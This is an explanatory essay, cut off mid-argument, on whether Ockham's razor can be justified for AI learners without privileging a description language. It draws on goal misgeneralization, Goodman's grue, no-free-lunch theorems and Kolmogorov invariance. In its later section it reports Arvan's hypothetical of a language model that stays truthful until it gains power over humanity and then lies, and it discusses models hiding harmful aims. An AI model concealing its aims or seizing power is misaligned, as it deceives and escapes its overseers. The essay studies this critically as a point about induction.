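# Can Ockham's razor be justified for AI systems without a privileged description language?

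## What simplicity means for a learning system

Ockham's razor is the principle that, of several explanations that fit the evidence equally well, one should prefer the simplest. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, although the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *Occam's Razor* (2016) that Ockham did not state it in any of the senses now in common use. Researchers in machine learning often appeal to it because a system that learns from examples nearly always has many ways to fit them. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical version, in which the best explanation is the simplest one that explains the observations, and the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, "in some programming language". Most of the difficulty comes from leaving the language unspecified, because the choice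 of language can change which explanation is shortest.

### A tie that the data cannot break

In a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. After enough practice, the agent runs right, jumps over the obstacles and collects the coin nearly every time. Its success could mean that it has learned to reach the coin or just to go right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such a game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and when they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it.

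More levels of the same kind would not help. The two rules earn the same reward on every such level, so *CoinRun* (2023), a study of the same game, treats "get the coin" and "go to the right" as equivalent there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same ways of acting are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. Under other conditions, different ways of acting can be optimal for each objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained model competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

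Each candidate is a *hypothesis*, a rule that predicts what will be observed or which output belongs to each input. In the game, the input is a picture of the level and the output is a move. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization depends mostly on this bias, since the conditions that make it possible (varied training and a stand-in goal that correlates with the real one) are so common.

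*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which many more than two hypotheses fit the data. An unknown function sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. Most people would guess 0, assuming that f(x) = x. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit the observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers. A learner that treated them all alike would give each answer a probability of 1 in 19, the same as before it saw any data.

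Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner can't get its bias from experience alone. They apply the same count to whole learning problems, treating each past problem as a single observation. The problems already solved then leave the next one as open as the three points left f(0). Experience helps real learners only because they start with some bias about how one problem resembles another.

A bias can be a restriction, which removes hypotheses, or a preference, which keeps them and ranks them. For example, an agent whose camera could not register coins would have a restriction, because it could never learn "reach the coin". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses this distinction. Ockham's razor in its usual form is a preference. The "soft" bias that Wilson (2025) recommends for explaining neural networks in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious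 or Different* is also a preference. It combines a very flexible set of hypotheses with a mild preference for the simpler ones that fit the data.

### Codes and priors

One way to express a preference between hypotheses is with a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave the data. "Go right" and "reach the coin" predict the training levels equally well, so this ratio is 1. If the prior favours "go right" by four to one, the odds are still four to one after a million training levels.

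The other way is with lengths. A *description language* is a fixed scheme for writing hypotheses down, which gives each one a length in binary digits (bits). The scheme should be *prefix-free*, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a codeword ends. The set 0, 10 and 11 is prefix-free, but 0, 10 and 01 is not, because 01 begins with 0. Both examples come from Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, which presents lengths and probabilities as two notations for the same thing.

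Short codewords are scarce. If a scheme uses 0 as a complete word, no other word can start with 0, so that word takes up half of the available room. The word 10 takes up another quarter. In general, a word of length L takes up a share of 2^(−L), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality). Non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1 can serve as probabilities, so a language in which hypothesis h has length L(h) yields the prior P(h) = 2^(−L(h)). Conversely, any prior P yields a language in which h takes about −log₂ P(h) bits, rounded up to a whole number.

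Here are four hypotheses about the coin game, all of which fit the training levels, in two languages.

| Hypothesis | Word in language A | Prior from A | Word in language B | Prior from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0 | 1/2 | 1110 | 1/16 |
| Go to the wall at the end | 10 | 1/4 | 110 | 1/8 |
| Reach the coin | 110 | 1/8 | 10 | 1/4 |
| Go right if the coin is at the right-hand end, otherwise go left | 1110 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |

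(Each prior adds up to 15/16. The missing sixteenth belongs to the word 1111, which neither language uses.)

In language A, "go right" is the simplest hypothesis and is four times as probable as "reach the coin". Language B has the same four words in the opposite order, so "reach the coin" is now four times as probable as "go right", and the strangest rule is the simplest. Each hypothesis still prescribes the same moves on any level. A different choice of basic words can make a conditional rule the short one, as in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" example. That example is the standard answer to the objection that B is rigged because, in any sensible language, the strangest rule needs an "if" and the others don't.

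A developer can likewise convert any prior into a code. Suppose a developer has a hunch about the four rules and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ideal code lengths are about 1.3, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 bits, which round up to 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the codewords 00, 01, 100 and 1010 have these lengths. The hunch can now be expressed as a preference for short descriptions, even if it had nothing to do with simplicity.

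Every prior, then, is a simplicity preference in some language. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" appears to be a catch-all term for any preference one might have. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg observes that "simple" is relative to a way of measuring length, just as "probable" is relative to a probability distribution. Even a learner that considers the four rules equally likely has a language, with the words 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which no rule is simpler than another. If we say that a learner prefers simple hypotheses without specifying the language, we have said only that it has a prior.

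One constraint holds in every description language. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that at most 2^k hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, most must have long descriptions, and the prior must eventually fall toward zero. This limits how many hypotheses can be simple but doesn't determine which ones are.

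Yang and colleagues also show where the choice of language matters. They consider a learner that returns the shortest hypothesis consistent with its data. If the n training examples are independent draws from one source, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on further draws from that source is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, where L is the length of the chosen hypothesis. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, suppose a learner using language A returns "go right" and a learner using language B returns the conditional rule, each one bit long in its own language. Both get the same guarantee, an error rate of at most about 0.37 percent on new levels with the coin at the right. The guarantee does not cover levels with the coin on a ledge halfway along, where the first agent runs on to the right-hand wall and the second presses itself against the left-hand edge.

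### Three questions about simplicity

People who say that AI systems follow Ockham's razor can mean any of three claims, and they can easily argue for one while believing another.

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, asks for a rational reason to believe that a learner's preference for simplicity helps us attain epistemic ends, such as making fewer errors. The fact that short rules are easier to store or nicer to look at does not provide such a reason. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, likewise grants that simple theories have an obvious practical and aesthetic appeal, but finds it puzzling how simplicity could be a guide to truth.

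Experiments can determine whether a given training process is biased toward simplicity, because that is a question about a mechanism. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, report such a bias and describe it as one of many inductive biases that these networks probably have. An experimenter must choose a measure of complexity, but for this purpose a measure is good if it tracks what the network does, and it needs no philosophical justification.

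A developer who has watched the agent collect a million coins must guess what it will do when the coin moves, and may ask whether simplicity is a sound basis for predicting what it has learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports successful forecasts of roughly this sort, using description lengths to predict which features of the data a model will rely on as the training set grows. Forecasts can also be made without simplicity. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts agents' preferences among goals from descriptions of their training, and a predictive model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also worked for agents trained in two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the philosophical debate into the definition, usage and justification of simplicity principles. That list does not include forecasting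 what another learner has concluded, which is probably what the developer cares about most.

The answers can differ. If training favours "go right" because something in the network's design makes that rule short, the developer can correctly forecast "go right" even if no learner has a good reason to prefer it. Conversely, a proof that learners ought to prefer simple hypotheses would not show that gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, prefers them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn think that recent explanations of deep learning's success confuse the two questions. Those explanations point to a property of individual trained models, such as a low norm (roughly, small parameter values) or a short description, and call it simplicity. They argue that no theorem connects this property to good performance on new data, so the explanations rely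 on the word "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a theorem.

### The re-encoding test

A justification of Ockham's razor that privileges no description language must give the same advice after every hypothesis has been renamed or re-encoded. The re-encoding can change the words for the hypotheses, but not what each hypothesis predicts or what counts as a single observation, because changing those would change the learning problem.

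"Choose the hypothesis with the shortest description" fails the test because it recommends "go right" in language A and the conditional rule in language B. Sterkenburg notes that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, we can design another language that makes it complex. "Discard whatever contradicts the data" passes because renaming doesn't change which hypotheses it discards, but it doesn't help us choose among the rest. "Treat all the remaining hypotheses alike" also passes, but it is the policy that left every value of f(0) at 1 in 19. Advice can easily pass if it has no preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, but a defender of the razor needs advice that passes and still favours some of them over others.

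Requiring the learner to fix its language before it sees the data prevents one abuse. As Grünwald observes, once the data are in, one can always design a code that describes exactly those data in a single bit. But a learner could still adopt either A or B in advance, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Grünwald has a better answer to the charge that description length is arbitrary. The refined version of the theory prescribes a particular code for a whole class of hypotheses, and the resulting complexity does not depend on how anyone labels the members. Suppose a class contains only "go right" and "reach the coin", and the coin lies behind the agent in two levels. The first rule gives right in both levels and the second gives left in both, so the class can produce two of the four possible patterns of answers, whatever the codewords are. Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel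 also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that measures of this kind have a robustness that any measure of a single hypothesis must lack. But they rank classes, not the single rule that the agent in the game ends up with.

Sceptics in Goodman's line hold that every formal razor depends on a choice of language, so none can be justified without privileging one. Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen machine, reply that the lengths for any two general-purpose machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Others concede that some language must be privileged and argue for a particular one, such as the one that a reasoner's existing information makes most accessible. The philosopher Kevin Kelly argues that a learner who prefers simple hypotheses reaches the truth with fewer changes of mind, without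 claiming that those hypotheses are more likely to be true. Statistical learning theorists look for simplicity in classes of hypotheses, and guarantee that performance on the training data will be a fair guide to performance on new data from the same source.

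## Goodman's riddle and the case against a language-free razor

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed what he called the new riddle of induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The old riddle came from David Hume, who argued in 1739 that past regularities do not by themselves justify any prediction about the future. Goodman's riddle remains even if we grant that the future will resemble the past. Some past regularities lead to contradictory predictions, so we have to choose which ones to extend. A sceptic about Ockham's razor argues that the rule "choose the simplest" does not determine this choice until somebody has picked a language.

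### Grue and bleen

The definitions of *grue* and *bleen* depend on some future time T, such as the start of 2030. An object is *grue* if it is examined before T and is green, or is not examined before T and is blue. An object is *bleen* if it is examined before T and is blue, or is not examined before T and is green.

Every emerald examined so far is green. Each was examined before 2030, so each is also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The hypotheses disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2030, which are green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. The grue hypothesis doesn't require any emerald to change colour. If it is true, an emerald dug up in 2031 will have been blue all along.

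Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". This is the reply to most people's first reaction, which is that "grue" is a rigged word because its definition mentions a date. The table gives both vocabularies for the same objects.

| First examination | Word in English | Word in the grue language |
|---|---|---|
| Before T | green | grue |
| Before T | blue | bleen |
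| At T or later, or never | green | bleen |
| At T or later, or never | blue | grue |

An object is green if somebody examines it before T and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. It is blue if somebody examines it before T and it is bleen, or if nobody does and it is grue. These definitions have the same form as the earlier ones, with "green" and "blue" swapped for "grue" and "bleen". In the grue language, our ordinary hypothesis that all emeralds are green sounds contrived. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives a version of it: "All emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards."

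The rule "prefer predicates without dates" therefore fails the re-encoding test. An English speaker who follows it predicts green emeralds in 2031, while a speaker of the grue language who follows it predicts blue ones. Yet translating a hypothesis between the languages doesn't change its predictions. We could save the rule by saying that "green" is *really* undated and "grue" is not, but then we have privileged a language. Goodman did this by favoring words that people have long used in successful predictions, and other philosophers do it by appealing to natural properties.

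A better objection is that we can see that a stone is green without looking at a clock, whereas we need a clock to see that it is grue. *green emeralds grue diamonds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops this idea for a variant of grue that depends on the current time. On Earth, we learn an object's colour and the time separately. The post imagines a planet where several green suns are always up and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there glow green at some hours and blue at others, so the inhabitants have an everyday word for "grue" and can recognise a grue object by testing its hardness, without a clock. The post concludes that categories are natural only relative to the universe we inhabit, and it warns people who would build such categories into an AI that the facts behind them could change. The clock objection favours "green", but it relies on what we have learned about our own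 world so far, and the sceptic asks why we should expect that to hold after T.

### Which regularities to project

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) treats the riddle as the general problem of selecting scientific models. Scorzato points out that Goodman needed only a minimal example to identify the problem, and that a solution for "grue" alone would not solve it.

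Regularities that mention times are often the right ones to project. A maple leaf is green until autumn and red afterwards, so a botanist who refused to use predicates that mention times would predict the wrong colour for autumn. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) describes a similar case in which successive emeralds alternate between green and blue. After enough alternations, it seems reasonable to expect the pattern to continue, but a learner who counts only how many emeralds were green and how many were blue will keep giving green a probability of about one half.

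Neth also uses two emeralds to show how the choice of vocabulary affects a prior. Each emerald can be green (G) or blue (B), so there are four possible sequences. Here, an emerald is grue if it is the first one and green, or the second one and blue. A person who wants to treat the possibilities fairly might give equal probability to the four sequences, to the three possible numbers of green emeralds (none, one or two), or to the three possible numbers of grue emeralds. In the last two cases, sequences with the same number of green or grue emeralds split that number's probability equally.

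| What gets equal probability | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each number of green stones | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each number of grue stones | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

All three priors give the second emerald an even chance of being green before anyone looks at the first. After seeing one green emerald, a person who counts greens becomes more confident that the next is green, and a person who counts grues becomes less confident. Both learn from experience in the same way, but in different vocabularies. A person who gives every sequence the same probability learns nothing. If there are 100 emeralds and the first 99 are green, that person still gives the last one a probability of 1/2 of being green.

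The statistical condition of exchangeability doesn't break the tie between green and grue, because it depends on which predicates it is applied to. A prior is *exchangeable* if the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability. Suppose there are three emeralds, and the first counts as grue if it is green, while the other two count as grue if they are blue. The grue-counting prior then gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG a probability of 1/12. Both sequences have one green and two blue stones, so the prior is not exchangeable for green and blue. The green-counting prior fails in the same way if exchangeability is required for grue and bleen instead.

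Neth considers a reply that doesn't depend on vocabulary. If we draw the stones at random, and their colours are independent of when we observe them, then a prior that assigns probability 1 to drawing green first and blue second must be wrong, because we could have drawn the same stones in the other order. This is a good reason to reject such a prior, but it assumes that independence. The grue hypothesis contradicts that assumption, and we can't establish it for the remaining stones from those examined so far.

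The prior that gives every sequence the same probability, which Neth calls the "Hume point", is exchangeable in both vocabularies. The sceptic can generalise from this by requiring a rule for choosing priors to be fully neutral between languages. Such a rule can use only the names of the possible sequences, and must give the same prior however we shuffle those names. It therefore cannot distinguish between sequences and must choose the Hume point, which is the only prior in the table that cannot learn.

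### Counting the functions that fit

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, support a similar conclusion by counting. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which a learner guesses each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learning algorithms. Every algorithm makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history.

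This is because, whatever an algorithm guesses on a given morning, one of the two outcomes makes the guess right and the other makes it wrong. For any given algorithm, each pattern of right and wrong guesses therefore occurs in exactly one history. An algorithm that predicts tasty oatmeal after two tasty days has the same spread of errors across the eight histories as one that predicts the reverse, and as one that always guesses "tasty". If all eight histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate of one half.

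The earlier example of an unknown function on the numbers from 0 to 18 has the same structure. For each possible value of f(0), the same number of functions fit the three observations at 4, 8 and 11, because the values at the other 15 inputs are unconstrained.

A defender of simplicity might reply that we shouldn't consider all functions at once. The natural guess, f₁(x) = x, is a straight line, and there are only 19² = 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀ in this arithmetic. Its rival, f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), is a cubic, and there are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Some cubic will fit any three observations, so finding one that fits is unsurprising. Two observations determine a line, so the third tests it, and the line would fit the third by chance only one time in 19.

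But Ebtekar and colleagues show that f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Multiplied out, f₂ is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9. Two observations again determine a₁ and a₀, and the resulting function passes the test of the third. The three observations leave only f₁ among the lines and only f₂ in the other class. These two functions disagree on all 16 remaining inputs. If the true function is f₁, a learner who started with the lines predicts all 16 correctly, and a learner who started with the other class gets all 16 wrong. If the true function is f₂, the results are reversed.

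The second class looks like a cheat because its leading terms come from a polynomial built around the three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that it feels tailored, and ask what makes it feel more tailored than the class of lines. To apply Goodman's method, suppose someone uses a new notation that records each output y as y* = y − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The subtracted term is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the three observations look the same in both notations, just as the emeralds examined before T are both green and grue. In the new notation, f₂ is the straight line y* = x, the second class is the class of all straight lines, and f₁ is a cubic. Users of both notations would predict 0 for the input 0, but 0 in the new notation stands for 9 in the original.

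However, a person can easily write a program that settles on f₁ after the first observation, whereas nobody could have singled out f₂ without information equivalent to all three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues base their own defence of a language on this asymmetry, which concerns the information a learner already has, not just the functions themselves. We also can't assume that low-degree polynomials are simple in some absolute sense. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that sends the numbers from 0 to 9 to 0 and the rest to 10, which is easy to describe in words, but a preference for low degree would be disastrous for learning it.

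The same count applies to whole problems, so experience with earlier problems can't supply a learner's first bias. This includes experience accumulated through evolution, which people sometimes suggest gave us ours. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy model. An infinite population contains creatures that each compute some function from 0–18 to 0–18. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures that return that same number survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three correctly. If the first generation was an even sample of all functions, only one survivor in 19 will live through a new input on the fourth day, the same rate as guessing. Selection improves on chance on new inputs only if the initial population already favoured some functions over others.

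### Merit and encoding

The philosopher Mario Bunge objected to the razor more directly. According to the summary in Webb (1996), *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, Bunge argued in 1963 that a theory's complexity depends entirely on the language used to encode it, and that its acceptability should not depend on the choice of language. He allowed that the world itself might be simple, but saw no reason for its simplicity to match short sentences in an arbitrary language.

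In Webb's example, one rule classifies a person as positive if their age is between 20 and 40, and another does so if their age is between 20 and 30 or between 30 and 40. The second rule is longer, but both rules classify everyone the same way, so neither can be more accurate. A defender of the razor can handle this by measuring each rule by its shortest wording, which is the same for both. That works within one language, but it doesn't help with "green" and "grue", which make different predictions and swap lengths when we change languages.

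Webb then tried to show by experiment that simpler classifiers are not generally more accurate. He used C4.5, a once widely used program for learning decision trees, which classify an object by a series of tests such as "is A at most 5?" C4.5 stops adding tests once the tree accounts well enough for the training examples, so the tree can label large regions that contain no examples. In Webb's illustration, C4.5 labels everything with A at most 5 as positive, on the evidence of three positive examples. The corner of that region where B is above 5 contains no examples, but all five examples elsewhere with B above 5 are negative, so similarity suggests that the corner should be negative too.

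Webb's modified program, C4.5X, looks for such regions and adds a branch where the nearby evidence favours another label. The longer tree classifies every training example as before, so any difference in accuracy must come from new cases. Webb ran both programs on 13 public datasets, mostly medical, with 100 random splits of each into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. C4.5 produces both a full tree and a pruned (shortened) one, so there were 26 comparisons. The longer trees did significantly better in 15 and significantly worse in two, both on the same thyroid dataset. Most had about 50 percent more nodes. On the Pima diabetes data, for example, full trees grew from an average of 165 nodes to 239, and accuracy rose from 70.2 to 71.3 percent.

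These results count against a blanket claim that the smaller of two trees with the same training performance will usually predict better. They give less support to the wider case against simplicity. No gain was larger than 1.6 percentage points, and C4.5X starts from a tree that C4.5 has already kept small. Webb's tables also contain cases in which shortening a tree helped more than lengthening it. On a credit-rating dataset, pruning cut the average tree from 118 nodes to 51 and raised accuracy from 82.2 to 84.1 percent, while Webb's extra branches raised the full tree's accuracy to 83.0. (Pruning can change how a tree classifies its training examples, so this is not a test of the claim that Webb was attacking.)

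The experiments also replace one bias with another. Webb assumes that similar objects tend to belong to the same class, but admits that similarity also depends on description. On an ordinary scale, 16 is closer to 2 than to 64, but on a logarithmic scale it is closer to 64. Webb concludes that to learn rules in a language, we seem forced to assume that the language captures some relevant kind of similarity. This is Goodman's point, and it applies equally to C4.5 and C4.5X.

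### How much the sceptic has shown

The counting argument shows that data and logic alone don't justify preferring one hypothesis that fits the data over another. Some people draw a much stronger conclusion from it. Wolpert, for example, wrote that all learning algorithms are equivalent. This would make cross-validation, which picks the method that best predicts data held back from training, no better than a procedure that deliberately picks the worst method.

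Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion. To get from "this algorithm fails on most functions" to "this algorithm will probably fail", we must assume that all functions are equally probable. The sceptic has given no reason for this very strong assumption. If all functions are equally probable, the next output is random whatever has come before, so the sceptic is in effect assuming that learning is impossible. Having no idea which function is true is different from believing that the data are random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald replace Wolpert's claim with the weaker claim that no algorithm that takes only data as input can learn in every situation.

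They add that many standard algorithms take a second input, a class of hypotheses that the user supplies. We can then judge an algorithm by whether it does well relative to any class it is given. Statistical learning theory has proofs that, by this standard, picking the hypothesis with the fewest training errors is better than picking the one with the most. I think this answers Wolpert, but it doesn't justify the razor. A learner with the 361 straight lines and a learner with the 361 rivals can both use the better algorithm, and they will still predict different values for f(0).

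The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies the strong conclusion to AI safety in a 2025 Scientific American opinion article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two functions that a language model might have learned. The first is to tell humans the truth, and the second is to do so only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Both fit everything the model does before that date, so Arvan concludes that no research can establish whether a model will misbehave until it is too late.

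The premise is correct and comes from Goodman. That date has passed without any such event, which eliminates one dated rule and leaves all those with later dates. But the conclusion doesn't follow. The same reasoning would show that no research can establish whether emeralds will be green in 2031, and most of us think we have some evidence about that. If Arvan means that the evidence can never amount to proof, the point holds for every prediction. If he means that the evidence cannot make one function more probable than the other, he needs the assumption that Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject. His own remedy, deterring bad behaviour through police, military and social practices, has the same problem, because our evidence that deterrence works also comes from the past.

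Arvan also argues, independently of the riddle, that a model with harmful aims would have a reason to hide them until it could act on them. There is no comparable reason for an emerald to be blue if nobody examines it before 2030, so the dated rule is more worrying for models than for emeralds. How likely a model is to follow such a rule depends on what training tends to produce, which researchers can investigate.

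In practice, a learner may also project different features than we would. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. One explanation is that the networks rely on features that people find incomprehensible. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave humans a sense of similarity that suits the world. *Adversarial Examples* raises the question of whether deep networks might have a different starting point, free of some of the limits of human perception. If so, a rule that looks as contrived as "grue" to a developer could be an easy one for the network, and the developer's sense of simplicity would be a poor guide to what the network has learned.

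The sceptic's case can be stated more exactly for general-purpose programming languages. In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) proves that for any finite body of data, any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, and any ordering of those hypotheses, some such language ranks them by length in that order. He also argues that no language is simplest in itself, since each one looks simplest when we use it to describe the others. This rules out choosing a language by its own standard of brevity, but not choosing one on other grounds.

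In Muhlstein's theorem, the language is chosen after the data. If a learner instead fixes a language first and gives every hypothesis in it some probability, the data will eventually eliminate any false hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction, however short its description. Muhlstein accepts this, and holds that learning is possible from any such starting probabilities. But the amount of data needed depends on the language, and no finite amount is enough for every language.

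## The invariance theorem and the constant it leaves open

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity accept Muhlstein's theorem, but reply that the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, and that a learner who starts with a worse language will eventually predict as well as one who starts with a better one. Both claims are theorems, but people disagree about how much it matters that the fixed number can be large and that the learner can take a long time to catch up.

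### Shortest programs

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer U print x. In symbols, K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where |p| is the length of p in bits. U is the *reference machine*, and its programs serve as the description language. U must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer given suitable instructions.

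A string of a million zeros has low complexity in any ordinary programming language, because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in a million such strings can have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, uses programs to make predictions. Suppose we feed U an endless sequence of random bits from a fair coin. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that U's output begins with x. The random bits begin with any particular L-bit program with probability 2^(−L), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−L) over all the programs that print x and then possibly more. We skip any program that merely adds bits to one already counted. After seeing x,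 the learner predicts that the next symbol will be 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x).

We can also write the same prior as a weighted average, ξ(x) = Σ w(i)μ_i(x), where μ_i(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to x and w(i) is the weight of that hypothesis. The hypotheses include every rule that a program can compute, even rules that involve chance, such as "each emerald is green with probability 0.9". In a common version, hypothesis i has weight 2^(−K(i)), so short hypotheses weigh more but none has a weight of zero. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2007) calls this an essentially unique solution to the problem of choosing a prior.

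### The interpreter argument

The *invariance theorem* states that for any two reference machines U and V, there is a number c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c bits for every string x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where one constant bounds the difference between the two languages for all strings.

The proof is short. Because U is universal, there is an interpreter for V that runs on U. This is a string t such that U, given t followed by any program p for V, prints whatever V would print given p. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then t followed by p is a program for x on U, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|. In the same way, an interpreter t′ for U that runs on V gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |t′|. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on x, so the same c works for every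 string x.

Solomonoff called the string t "translation instructions", as quoted in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025). The argument requires that U can run V's programs unchanged. *Lecture Notes* mentions a machine that can simulate every other machine but doesn't meet this requirement, because the other machine's program must be supplied as a row of ones. A 20-bit program could become a row of a million ones, so no fixed constant bounds the difference in length.

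### What an unfortunate language costs a learner

We can use *log loss* to measure how much a bad prior worsens a learner's predictions. A learner who gave probability q to what happened loses −log₂ q bits, which is zero if q was 1, one bit if q was 1/2 and two bits if q was 1/4. Over a whole sequence x, the losses add up to −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave to x.

The weighted average ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w(i)μ_i(x). Therefore ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μ_i(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

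−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ_i(x) − log₂ w(i).

The learner's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ w(i) bits, however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg stresses that this bound on the learner's *regret* holds for every possible sequence, so it requires no assumption about where the data come from.

Suppose the true rule is deterministic and has a weight of 2^(−20). The rule has no log loss, so the learner's total log loss is at most 20 bits, however long it runs. The learner can therefore give the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. If changing the reference machine makes the rule c bits longer, this limit rises to 20 + c.

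Hutter proves a similar result for sources that involve chance. Suppose the data come from a *computable source*, meaning some program can calculate the true probability of each outcome. If we add up the distances between the learner's probabilities and the true ones at each step, the expected total is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source. Because this total is finite over infinitely many steps, the distances shrink to zero with probability 1. Two learners with different reference machines both converge on the true probabilities, so they also converge on each other.

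These results are a strong defence of universal priors. Suppose each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and that someone who knew the true probabilities would have an expected total loss of one million. By Hutter's bound, a learner who gave the true source a weight of only 2^(−1000) would have an expected total loss at most about 7.6 percent higher.

But Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, grant that the choice of prior can matter significantly in the short term, before predictions converge. Convergence is also guaranteed only for computable sources. Sterkenburg notes that for any two Solomonoff learners, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

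### What the constant permits

The invariance theorem starts with two universal machines and gives one constant that limits how much their complexities can differ on any string. The constant depends on the machines, so if we instead start with a string and one machine, we can find a second machine that assigns the string a complexity as far from the first machine's as we like.

We can make a string x simple by building a machine that prints x when its program starts with 0, and runs the rest of the program on U when it starts with 1. Then x has a complexity of one bit, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit. We can make x complicated by building a machine that runs programs for U but prints x only if the program starts with a million extra bits. Both machines are universal, and the invariance theorem holds for both. Sterkenburg writes that the difference in complexity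 for a given sequence can be "literally anything".

For example, suppose a village has recorded for a year which mornings its milk was sour. One hypothesis is that milk sours after warm nights, and another is that a witch did it. "A witch did it" is a short sentence in English, but in Solomonoff induction a hypothesis is a program that has to output the observations, so it must specify which mornings the witch chose and what she will do next. Suppose that on an ordinary machine U, the warm-nights program is 1,000 bits long, and a program in which the witch sours the milk every day from tomorrow is 1,001 bits long. The warm-nights hypothesis is then twice as probable as the witch hypothesis.

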